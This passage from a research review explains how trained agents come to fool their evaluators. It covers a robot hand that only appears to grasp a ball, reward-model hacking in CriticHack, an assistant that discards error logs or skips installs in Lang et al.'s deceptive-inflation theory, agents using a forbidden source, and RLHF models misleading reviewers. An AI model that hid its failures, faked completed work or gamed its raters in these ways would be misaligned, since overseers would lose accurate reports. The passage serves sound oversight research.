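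None of the summaries, including the varied ones, gave people an accurate picture of where the agent penalised for water needed more practice. The researchers used the places where an agent died as the correct answer, and this one usually died when a car hit it near the middle strip of grass. But it would also have been reasonable to answer that it needed practice on the river, so part of the error may come from how the researchers measured accuracy.

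People also differ in how they generalise from examples. A viewer might work out the agent's goal and predict its behaviour from that, or might expect it to repeat what it did in similar situations. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* describes simulations of both kinds of viewer. In some tasks, a summary designed for one kind didn't allow the other to reconstruct the agent's policy, but in others the same summary could serve both.

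How much this matters depends on what the summary is for. Someone choosing between two agents mainly needs to know where they differ, and can skip the hours in which they behave identically. But a summary of their disagreements may leave out a dangerous mistake that both agents make. To decide whether an agent is good enough to use at all, people also need to see what it usually does and how often it goes wrong.

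### Written summaries

A written summary can draw on far more behaviour than anyone would want to watch. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a program describe in words everything an agent observed and did during 50 attempts at a task. GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, then summarised the agent's habits from these descriptions. For example, it described an agent that could see only the squares next to it as moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning.

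The researchers compared these texts with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study with 192 people. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid. After watching two minutes of an agent's behaviour, people rated both kinds of summary, and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent.

They then had to use a summary to pick out the right agent from three short recordings. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents tested, but for the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were significantly more confident. As in the Frogger experiment, how people felt about a summary was a poor guide to how much it helped them.

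Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning also reviewed the texts for six agents. On average, they accepted 82% of the content, with partly correct statements counted as half. All the students who reviewed one summary rejected its claim that the agent often checked for walls in its path and on neighbouring squares.

Several participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had only descriptions of what the agent saw and did, so any reason in the text was a guess. The method also depends on the program that writes those descriptions. That program can list every visible object in a small grid, but in a kitchen it would have to leave things out, and a person reading only the summary would have no recording to check for what was missing.

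## A robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball

Even a recording of a whole attempt can mislead people, because a camera flattens the scene. In a 2017 post, OpenAI described training a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, with people judging videos of its attempts. The hand moved between the camera and the object (a ball, in the post's animation), which looked to the raters like a grasp. The designers then added thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth.

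Little else is known about the case, an anecdote from a blog post that doesn't report the number of raters or the success rates before or after the change. The anecdote shows that this kind of mistake can happen, but not how often.

### The view from one camera

How wide something looks in a picture depends on its width divided by its distance from the camera. Suppose a ball is 6 cm wide and 100 cm from the camera, a ratio of 0.06. A gripper 90 cm from the camera with its fingers 5.4 cm apart has the same ratio, so in the picture the fingers appear to touch both sides of the ball, although the gripper is 10 cm in front of it.

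The trick also works with the fingers 4.8 cm apart at 80 cm, or 4.2 cm apart at 70 cm. A real grasp is therefore just one of many positions along a line that look much the same. It is also the hardest to achieve, because the fingers have to close around the ball and hold it, while a fake grasp only requires the hand to hover somewhere on the line.

The picture contains some clues that the robot isn't holding the ball. At 90 cm the hand looks about 11% larger than it would at the ball, and the ball never hides any part of it. If the robot raises its hand, the ball stays where it is, so a clip that includes the lift shows that the grasp failed. But a rater who spends a few seconds on each pair can easily miss the first two clues, and the clip may end before any lift.

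### Why training finds the look-alike

The usual explanation has three steps:

1. Raters give real and apparent grasps the same labels, because they look the same.
2. The reward model learns from those labels and gives both the same score.
3. Training settles on whichever of the two is easier to find.

Training can favour an apparent grasp over a real one even if raters aren't fooled every time. Suppose they prefer the real grasp in 60% of direct comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the real grasp then scores only 0.4 higher. If a miss scores 0, an apparent grasp might score 3 and a real one 3.4. Early in training, an agent that tries for a real grasp might succeed one time in ten, for an average of 0.34. If hovering looks like a grasp nine times in ten, it averages 2.7. Training then favours hovering until the agent can grasp the ball almost 80% of the time, but an agent that hovers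 gets little practice at grasping.

The reward model can make the same mistake even if it receives exact positions from the simulator, which make the 10 cm gap obvious. If the labels are the same with and without the gap, training doesn't teach the model to take it into account.

*CriticHack* (2026) tests the claim about training, using learned reward models in place of human raters. The researchers trained a robot policy to open a drawer, with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. Most failed attempts make little progress and score low, but acting on the wrong object looks like progress and scores much higher. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both real successes and wrong-object failures. This can happen even when the model scores real successes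 higher than wrong-object failures.

The researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of objects in a stacking task would cause trouble. In the one they predicted, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong object rose from 20% to 69%, but it didn't rise in the other two. The same behaviour also appeared with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

Real and apparent successes can both become more common during training as obvious failures become rarer, so training doesn't necessarily settle on one or the other. An agent whose success rate is rising may therefore also be learning behaviour that only looks like success.

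*SOLE-R1* (2026) reports similar problems when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supply the reward. Training failed mainly because the agent found behaviour that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. The models missed brief events, misread partly visible objects, and gave credit when things were merely close together or lined up. This last error is very like mistaking a hand in front of the ball for a grasp. Human raters may make such mistakes less often, so these experiments support the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs with human raters.

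OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators", but training can produce this behaviour without any intent to deceive, or even any information about the evaluators. The hand drifts into the line of sight by chance, the reward goes up, and the algorithm makes that movement more likely. Moving the camera after training could help show whether a policy had learned more than a rewarded position. If it had learned to respond to the camera's position, it would move the hand to the new line of sight. Otherwise, the hand would keep hovering in the old place, where it would no longer appear to grasp the ball. The post mentions no such test.

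### Depth lines, more cameras and touch sensors

Depth lines are an easy fix for this mistake. They help a rater see how far the hand is from the ball, but not whether the fingers are pressing hard enough to lift it.

A second camera, filming from the side, shows that the 10 cm gap is wider than the ball. The cameras have to be well apart, though. If the second is only 10 degrees round from the first, the gap looks less than 2 cm wide, and at 30 degrees about 5 cm. With two well-separated cameras, the hand can line up with the ball in both pictures only if it is at the ball.

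A second view helps only if the judge combines it with the first. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 vision-language models could judge 2,197 recorded robot attempts, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. One of the errors closely resembles the 2017 case. From the first camera, a robot seemed to be holding some grapes, but its jaws had never closed on them, and two other cameras showed the grapes still on the table. The model received all three views and judged the attempt a success.

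On precise assembly work, no model scored above 0.60, even with views from two outside cameras and one on the robot's wrist. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the models were reliable when success depended on which object had moved, but close to guessing when it depended on contact. Cropping the pictures to the relevant area raised the best model's average score by only about two percentage points.

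Touch sensors measure contact directly. *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026) warns that visual checks of a lift can be unreliable when the hand hides the object. A detector using joint positions, touch and the sound of contact, but no outside camera, reached 98.6% agreement with the reference labels. Adding a camera raised this only to 99.1%.

But internal sensors miss things too. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot and kept only the attempts that its own automatic check had counted as successes. Among these, 48% of the attempts to pass a cube from one arm to the other had actually failed, as had 32% of the attempts to insert a peg into a socket. Bedi then tested how many of these false successes two kinds of detector could catch.

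| Task | Caught from joint movements | Caught from the final camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

Bedi regards the figures for joint movements as optimistic, because the simulated sensors had no noise. Adding force readings made no measurable difference.

Each of these remedies covers only a gap that somebody has noticed. OpenAI added the lines after seeing the trick. A touch sensor would rule out hovering, but the hand could still trigger the sensor by pressing the ball against the table without gripping it. Someone would have to notice that too and add a check for lifting.

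Checks are useful even though the objection is right that no list of them is ever complete. Each one removes some look-alikes, and the aim is to make the remaining ones harder to find than a real grasp. Designers can also look for high-scoring failures before training starts, because the rule in *CriticHack* needs only attempts by the initial policy. They still need better evidence than the reward model has, such as footage from a second camera, to recognise those attempts as failures.

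### A cost that no camera shows

Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty for large torques from the scoring of their simulated robots. Torque is the turning force a motor applies at a joint, and a person watching can't see it directly. More cameras wouldn't have helped, because a hand squeezing a hard ball gently looks the same as one squeezing it ten times as hard.

In this case raters lack information about torque rather than believing something false, so their answers don't train the agent to keep it low. On a real robot, high torque can waste energy and wear out parts.

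Removing the penalty made the comparison between human and simulated raters fairer, because both then judged things a person could see. It also means the good results from those experiments don't show whether the agents used reasonable amounts of force. An engineer who cares about torque can measure it and subtract a penalty from the learned reward without asking the raters. This works for anything that someone thinks to penalize and a sensor can record.

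### How people compare robot videos

The study behind *FARPLS* asked 12 people, most with little knowledge of robotics, to compare 36 pairs of recordings of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. They then watched recordings of their own screens and explained their choices.

All of them put either safety or efficiency first. They judged safety by collisions and by how close objects came to each other or to the table's edge, and efficiency by speed, time and path length. Many also mentioned smoothness, or the angle of the can or gripper. They couldn't see contact force or power use in the videos, but said they would take both into account if they had the figures.

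People also changed their standards partway through. One participant first thought the robot must never knock a can over, because it couldn't pick the can up again. After seeing it pick up a fallen can, he gave collisions a different priority. Fitting one reward model to all his answers would assume they followed one rule. Another participant failed to notice a can bumping the table, and a third called the work "incredibly tedious". All 12 preferred the front view to the other camera angles, so people may not use other views even when they are offered.

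In a follow-up, 42 people compared 105 pairs each, plus 10 repeats. Half used a plain interface. The other half also had buttons that jumped to moments such as collisions, and charts that highlighted unusual measurements. They also started with more varied pairs, to get an idea of the range of behaviour.

| | Plain interface | With aids |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
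| Time per pair | about 12 seconds | about 16 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The difference in confidence was not statistically significant. Nor did the groups differ significantly in how much they thought they might be overlooking.

The aids made people more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since a rater fooled by a camera angle may give the same wrong answer twice. The robot completed the task in every recording used in the follow-up, so people were only comparing better and worse successes. The study therefore can't show how well they recognise failures.

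Appearance can matter to people more than the task's score. In *Residual Reward Models*, volunteers watching clips of a robot arm opening a window sometimes preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy. The score depends only on how close the window is to its open position and how close the gripper is to the handle, so graceful movement earns nothing extra. The volunteers may have understood what happened and simply wanted something the score doesn't measure. The study doesn't report how often they made such choices. A taste for tidy movement could make people more likely to favor a false grasp over a real one, because a hand hovering steadily in front of a ball looks tidier than one that fumbles before it gets a grip.

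Researchers can ask raters to judge style and success separately. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving toast to a plate. In one recording it uses its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Two careful raters could easily disagree about which is better overall without either being wrong.

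Their method lets raters name the qualities that matter, such as speed or hygiene, and choose the better recording on each. For the toast task, raters made more than 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of recordings, using 41 different labels. Each judgement took less time than a single overall choice because raters had to watch each pair only once to give about five answers.

On four tasks with a real robot, the method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. Some of the benefit may come from having more answers. When the number of comparisons was the same, the method succeeded 84% of the time in a simulated task of sorting objects into containers, compared with 79% for overall preferences, a difference within the margin of error. But it kept a large advantage in another simulated task, placing a nut on a peg.

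Torne and colleagues' method asks raters separate questions, so they don't have to weigh a smooth miss against a clumsy success in a single vote. But the method can't correct a misleading view. If the ball only appears to be in the hand, a rater will still answer the question about the grip incorrectly.

### How often people misjudge success

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how often people misjudge a robot's success from video, using an independent record of what happened. Recent work mostly reports how often people agree with each other:

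- In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people chose the better of two robot videos. They were unanimous on 78.5% of 200 pairs in one setting and 80% in another.
- In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), agreement between people who annotated robot failures was 92.5%.
- In *RoboGrade* (2026), reviewers checked 756 recordings flagged as doubtful, and the final verdict on task completion matched the initial one in 73.2% of them. They also checked 400 recordings that had not been flagged and accepted all the labels for 90% of these. The reviewers could see the initial labels, which may have made them more likely to agree.

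If three people each chose the better video 93% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would all agree about 80% of the time. But raters can make the same mistake, and three people looking at the 2017 hand could all have wrongly concluded that it was holding the ball.

Most tests of automatic judges can't reveal such human mistakes, because they use human labels as the correct answers. *PROVE* (2026) compares its judge with 6,500 human verdicts and counts 206 disagreements as the judge's errors. In 160 of them, the judge accepted an attempt that people had marked as a failure. The hard cases include appliances that switched on only briefly and doors that stopped a few millimetres short of closing. People evidently noticed many such failures, but these figures don't show how many they missed.

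People seem to be better than models at judging robot clips. *RoboReward* (2026) found that leading models made mistakes that people could easily catch. One model gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. The closest measurement of human accuracy is the 2022 test in the simulated Playhouse, where raters reached nearly 90% balanced accuracy on episodes with known answers, but that test wasn't designed around misleading camera angles.

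A better measurement would be fairly easy to make. Bedi's simulator recorded the true position of every object without passing it to the detectors, so researchers could show people the same videos and count how many of the false successes they accept.

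## An installation error the rater cannot see

The people who judged the robot hand at least had a picture of the hand and the ball. People who judge an assistant working on a computer often have only a log, the text that appears as its commands run, and a log can mislead them by leaving something out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what training does in such cases.

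In the main example, an assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card on a user's computer and then tries to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. If the CUDA installation fails, an error message normally appears in the log. But the assistant can discard error messages by adding a few characters to its command, and then the log shows only the driver installation. The log looks the same if the assistant installs the drivers and never attempts CUDA.

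Such a log is a partial observation, a record that leaves out some of the events that mattered. The theory assumes that the agent sees everything on the computer while the rater sees only the log.

### The value a rater perceives

Suppose, for simplicity, that half of all attempts to install CUDA fail. A working installation is worth 6 to the rater, and not attempting one is worth 0. A failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −10 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing.

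A rater who sees a silent log has to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues describe this guess as a belief, which gives a probability to each trajectory that could have produced the log. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant attempted nothing. The silent log then seems to be worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. In general,

$$\text{perceived value of a log} = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \text{log}) \times \text{true value of } h$$

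where h stands for each trajectory the rater considers possible.

The rater then chooses between logs by the Bradley-Terry formula, with perceived values in place of sums of rewards. A silent log has a perceived value of −2 and a log with an error message has −5, a difference of 3, so the rater picks the silent log 95% of the time. If the silent log hides a failure, a rater who knew this would pick the other log more than 99% of the time.

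Ordinary training treats these answers as judgements of what really happened. With enough answers, the reward model can learn the difference in perceived value between any two logs, because each probability in the formula corresponds to exactly one difference. It therefore scores a hidden failure at −2 instead of −10. As with the robot hand, giving the reward model the full record doesn't prevent this. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy with the highest average score, which is the policy that looks best to the rater. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

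### When hiding errors looks best

The table shows the true average value of the assistant's three options, and the average value as it appears to raters with different levels of suspicion. Suspicion is the probability a rater assigns to there having been a failure when the log is silent.

| Assistant's policy | True value | Perceived, 20% suspicion | Perceived, 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt CUDA with normal logging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
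| Attempt CUDA and discard errors | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Don't attempt CUDA | 0 | −2 | −6 |

Normal logging is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5, and the rater judges it correctly because the log shows what happened. Discarding errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2, but the rater with 20% suspicion values it at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, so the assistant learns in training to hide its failures.

The two ways of trying to install CUDA differ only when the installation fails. The rater then sees either an error message, worth −5, or a silent log, which they value at −10 multiplied by their suspicion. Hiding the error looks better to the rater as long as their suspicion is below 50%, regardless of how often installations fail.

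Lang and colleagues show that if a hidden failure is worth r less than a visible one, hiding errors looks better to the rater whenever suspicion is below 5 / (5 + r). In the example r is 5, so the threshold is 50%. If r were 45, the threshold would be 10%, because even a small chance of something terrible makes a silent log look bad. If r were 0, the rater would judge hidden and visible failures equally bad, and hiding errors would look better at any suspicion below 100%. When the researchers trained agents in a small simulation of the task with different penalties and levels of suspicion, the agents switched policy exactly at the thresholds the formula gives.

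They call this behaviour deceptive inflation. They measure how much the rater overestimates each trajectory, counting 0 if the rater is right or underestimates it. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if the rater overestimates it more on average and it also looks better to the rater. When the assistant discards errors, the rater overestimates each failure by 8, which averages to 4 over all attempts. With normal logging, the rater doesn't overestimate any attempt.

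As with the robot hand, this can happen without any intention to deceive. The user is left with the same false belief either way, though someone who reserves the word "deception" for deliberate acts may object to using it here.

### A log that nobody wants to read

Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and then tries to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. This time the log normally shows only errors, so an empty log may mean that the installation succeeded. The assistant can request a detailed log that proves it did, but that log is long and tedious to read.

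A quiet success is worth 5, a success with the long log 4, a failure −1 and no attempt 0. Half of the attempts fail. The rater's trust is the probability that a silent log comes from a quiet success rather than a skipped installation.

| Assistant's policy | True value | Perceived, 10% trust | Perceived, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
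| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With 10% trust, the long log looks best to the rater, so the assistant learns to write out details that the rater would rather not see. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, after the psychological effect in which people come to depend on outside rewards to keep working. A policy shows overjustification relative to a reference policy if raters underestimate it less on average but its true value is lower. With the long log, the rater no longer underestimates the assistant, but the average true value falls from 2 to 1.5.

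The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on last week's work. If the student spends the whole hour on it, the adviser learns more about that work, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

At 90% trust, the assistant learns to skip installing NumPy, because a trusting rater gives it credit for work it never did. It switches between the two policies at 30% trust. Quiet installation is the best policy, but it doesn't look best to the rater at any level of trust, because it produces an error message when it fails, while skipping the installation always produces the same silent log as a successful quiet installation.

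The CUDA example can go wrong in the same way. If only 30% of installations succeed, an honest attempt is worth −1.7 on average, so the assistant should leave CUDA alone. But a rater with 60% suspicion values leaving it alone at −6 and hiding errors at −2.4, so the honest attempt looks best to them. The assistant then learns to make attempts that will probably fail, because an error message shows the rater that it isn't hiding one.

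### Why at least one of them must appear

Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best to the rater but isn't, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look best to the rater.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that the rater chooses according to perceived values, and that training has unlimited answers and finds the policy that looks best. The proof starts from an equation that holds for any policy, using averages over its trajectories:

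$$\text{perceived value} - \text{true value} = \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

The policy that looks best has a higher perceived value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its perceived value minus its true value must be larger. That difference can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. If overestimation rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If underestimation falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, because it is also worth less.

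In the CUDA example, the left side rises from 0 with normal logging to 4 when errors are discarded, entirely because of overestimation. In the NumPy example with 10% trust, it rises from −2.25 with quiet installation to 0 with the long log, entirely because there is less underestimation.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. It doesn't show how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or how much harm the difference does. Its labels can also fit poorly. In the NumPy example with 90% trust, skipping the installation counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, because the rater had slightly underestimated quiet installation and doesn't underestimate skipping. But an assistant that skips the work and leaves a silent log has done little to justify itself. The two worked examples are more informative than the theorem, because they show which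 beliefs lead to which behaviour.

An agent can also mislead the rater without choosing badly. In one of the paper's smaller examples, the rater overestimates the best available action because its result looks just like an even better one that the agent can rarely achieve, but training still selects that action.

In another example, the agent can't control whether an episode starts well or badly. After a bad start, it passes up a reward because collecting it would reveal how the episode began. With different payoffs, it accepts a loss to reveal a good start. Raters who judge by results therefore encourage an agent to manage what they learn about its luck as well as its work.

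### Allowing for the rater's beliefs

Ordinary training is part of the problem because it treats the rater as having seen everything. A method that accounted for what the rater believed after seeing each log could search for rewards that explain the rater's answers under those beliefs.

In the NumPy example, a rater with 10% trust values a silent log at 0.5. By combining other logs in which it is clear what happened, the method works out that skipping NumPy is worth 0. It can then solve 0.1 × (quiet success) + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 to find that a quiet success is worth 5. An agent trained on that value correctly installs NumPy quietly.

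This repair doesn't work for the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to discard errors. Suppose the rater thinks both cases are equally likely and values the log at 6. The method can then determine only that the two kinds of success are worth 6 on average. They could be worth 6 each, or a success with normal logging could be worth 0 and a success with errors discarded 12. With the second pair of values, discarding errors is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−10) = 1 and normal logging is worth −2.5, so the agent still learns to hide its failures.

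Collecting more answers doesn't help, because a rater with either goal would answer every question identically. Lang and colleagues call what remains the ambiguity. Let D(h) be the difference between the values that two goals give to a trajectory h. The two goals produce the same feedback if

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \text{log})\, D(h) = 0 \quad \text{for every log}$$

In the CUDA example, D is −6 for one kind of success and +6 for the other, and the two cancel because the rater thinks them equally likely. (Adding the same constant to the value of every trajectory also leaves the answers unchanged, but this does no harm because the best policy stays the same.)

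The method also assumes that a trajectory's value is the sum of the rewards for the situations in it, which rules out many possible differences. This leaves no ambiguity in the NumPy example, because the situations in a skipped installation also appear in trajectories with unmistakable logs, and the method can work out their rewards from those.

If several goals still fit the answers, the training method has to select one, and the result can be very bad. The researchers give an example in which some of these goals lead to even worse behaviour than ordinary training. They suggest looking for methods that handle this ambiguity cautiously, but leave that to future work.

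### Four small tests

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on both examples with a simulated rater. They gave the method the rater's exact beliefs and the exact probability of each choice for all 28 pairs of trajectories. They set the penalty for a hidden failure or a long log at 1. The ten training runs in each setting all led to the same policy.

| Package | Success rate | Rater's view of a silent log | Ordinary training | Training that allows for beliefs |
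|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Attempts CUDA openly | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Writes a long log | Installs quietly (best) |

Allowing for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four settings, while ordinary training never found it. But the researchers attribute the success in the second setting to luck, because the answers there also fit goals that lead to worse policies. The theory can therefore explain only the successes in the two NumPy settings. These are a fair demonstration that the mathematics works, but the problems are tiny, and the method was given everything about the rater except the rater's goal.

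### What the theory assumes about raters

Outside such problems, nobody has a list of a rater's beliefs. The method needs a probability for every trajectory that could have produced each log, and these probabilities differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues show that small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values, as long as there is no ambiguity. This helps when the assumed beliefs are nearly right, but not when the method assumes 20% suspicion and the true figure is 70%.

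Real raters also don't calculate averages over possible trajectories. The researchers call their assumption that they do optimistic, and expect the problems with real people to be at least as bad. They also show that for some tasks, no other way of choosing would work either. Their example is abstract, but it fits an assistant that can decline a job, do it properly or fake it. The real and fake results look the same, and a proper attempt occasionally breaks down and looks like a refusal. If raters prefer the finished result, faking scores higher because it never breaks down. If they prefer the refusal, the assistant declines, so neither preference gets the job done properly.

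In the theory, the rater's beliefs also stay the same throughout training. If the assistant has learned to discard errors and always attempts CUDA, every silent log hides a failure, yet the rater still assumes a 20% chance of one. A real person would probably become suspicious after finding CUDA missing a few times. Once they thought a hidden failure was more than 50% likely, they would start to favour normal logging in their answers, much as raters in the Atari games closed loopholes by continuing to give feedback after noticing them.

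Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help, however. When CUDA installations rarely succeed, a more suspicious rater gets pointless attempts instead of hidden failures, and in the NumPy example, long logs instead of skipped work. The rater needs accurate beliefs, which may mean being more suspicious in one task and less in another.

Lang and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's policy and how the task works would not be misled on average. Such a rater would know that this assistant attempts CUDA every time and discards the errors, so no output from that step must mean it failed. The rater could then calculate the policy's true value, 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2, without reading any logs. The researchers call this case unrealistic, because people rate an agent partly to find out what it does, and the policy keeps changing during training.

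Giving raters more information avoids having to guess their beliefs. After a CUDA installation, for example, someone could run a program that needs CUDA and see whether it works. For tasks where full checks take a lot of effort, Lang and colleagues mention combining a few of them with many easier judgements from partial records. Raters could also question the agent about what they can't see. That requires a way to get honest and understandable answers from it, which the researchers regard as an unsolved problem.

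Even a complete record of the installation wouldn't show what happens to the user afterwards. *RLHS* treats these consequences as a separate problem, because a rater can know everything that has happened so far and still mispredict the outcome.

### Beliefs about features

People reading a log are more likely to think "it probably installed fine" than to consider every sequence of events on the computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security flaw. The rater's score is the sum of the values of the features the rater believes are present. This approach also covers raters who have the full record but misunderstand it.

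In one example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes any of the code has a flaw, the scores contain no information about how bad a flaw would be. The scores would fit a goal that rewards security flaws just as well as they fit the evaluator's real goal.

Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator does notice a flaw, solves the problem. If working code scores 4 and working code with a noticed flaw scores −6, a flaw must lower the score by 10. The training method can then give −6 to the code in which the evaluator missed the flaw, although the evaluator gave it 4. The evaluator has to notice some flaws, but not all of them.

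To make this correction, the method needs information that the code contains a flaw and that the rater missed it. Developers with a tool that reliably found flaws could show its findings to the rater, who would then give the right score. The method is more useful when nobody can list the relevant features or explain them to a rater in time.

Lang and Forré also relax the requirement to know the rater's beliefs exactly. A substitute model is good enough if it "covers" the true one, meaning it can express every combination of goal and feedback that the true one could, and if it leaves no ambiguity about the goal. A model with too few assumptions covers almost anything but leaves too many goals possible, so the hard part is finding assumptions that are both true and restrictive.

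They illustrate this with a task based on the robot hand. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button when it is on the same square as the button. The rater sees the grid from below, so two squares in the same column look the same. A false goal could reward pressing in one arrangement and punish it in the mirror image, and the two would cancel out in everything the rater sees. If the method treats mirror-image arrangements as worth the same, it can rule this goal out. The rater's feedback then determines the right goal, even though the rater's view has not improved.

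For larger tasks, they suggest using a large pretrained model, because such models already seem to represent many human concepts. One copy would read the full record, and a second would imitate the rater's understanding, including the rater's blind spots. They would train a simple scoring layer on the second copy to reproduce the rater's scores, then attach it to the first copy to score what really happened.

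The imitation is the most speculative part. Lang and Forré propose prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They caution that a model can imitate a person's answers without representing the person's beliefs internally. If the record only leaves information out, the solution is simpler, because the reward model can learn from the same partial record the rater saw and be given the full record only afterwards.

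This small change could matter in the CUDA example. A reward model that reads the full record during training learns to score a discarded error above a visible one, because raters prefer logs that show no error. A reward model trained only on the logs doesn't learn this, so when it is later given the full record, it may score the discarded error as low as a visible one. Whether this would happen in practice is unknown, because the paper is purely theoretical.

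### Later experiments

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that somebody has to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work well for agents that use open-ended language. In one experiment, three small language models answered questions by searching for information, but could also get the correct answers from a forbidden source. Their use of that source rose from less than 1% of cases before training to nearly 100% after training that rewarded only task success.

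Only about 5% to 15% of the answers presented this material as the result of an ordinary search. The models mostly broke the rule without hiding it, presumably because the reward did not depend on how they got their answers.

Li and colleagues address the missing information instead of modelling anyone's beliefs. A second model reads the full trajectory and reports suspected deception, a third checks each report against the record, and the agent loses reward when the third model confirms the report. The second model keeps learning during training because agents often learned to evade a fixed one. Use of the forbidden source fell to zero, and the agents answered 38% to 47% of the questions correctly without it, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. The experiment supports the idea that agents exploit what the reward leaves out, but it provides no evidence about how people interpret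 an incomplete record, because no human raters took part in the training.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a measure of deception called belief misalignment, which matched human judgements of conversations more closely than the other measures tested. This suggests that people's idea of deception depends a good deal on what the listener ends up believing, as the definition of deceptive inflation assumes. Training language models with this measure as the reward made them substantially less deceptive, but the reward didn't come from people's choices, so the result doesn't show how suspicious a real rater would be on seeing a silent log.

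## Wrong answers that reviewers come to accept

Nobody could have found the failed installation from the log, because the log left it out. Reviewers can see the whole of an essay or a short program, so one with enough time and skill could find any mistake in it. But as with the robot hand, training on approval discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the wrong answers that remain may be harder to spot.

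Suppose a model writes 100 answers before training and 100 afterwards, and 50 are correct each time. Reviewers accept 45 of the correct answers each time, but they accept 20 of the wrong ones before training and 30 afterwards. The last column of the table shows a different model, which did improve and whose reviewers judge answers as well as before.

| | Before training | After, wrong answers more convincing | After, more answers correct |
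|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Correct answers accepted | 45 | 45 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| Approval | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| Reviewers' accuracy | 75% | 65% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Approval rises to 75% in both cases, so a developer who looks only at approval can't tell a better model from a more misleading one.

### Two tasks and 45 reviewers

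Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the 2017 training loop, applied here to text. They used versions of two language models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, that are very small by 2026 standards. They taught each model a task from examples, trained it further with a reward meant to stand in for human approval, and had people judge its work from before and after the reward training.

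The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithm problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

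For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing website Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to judge each answer, with the argument and the full passage in front of them. Ten computer science and engineering students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code.

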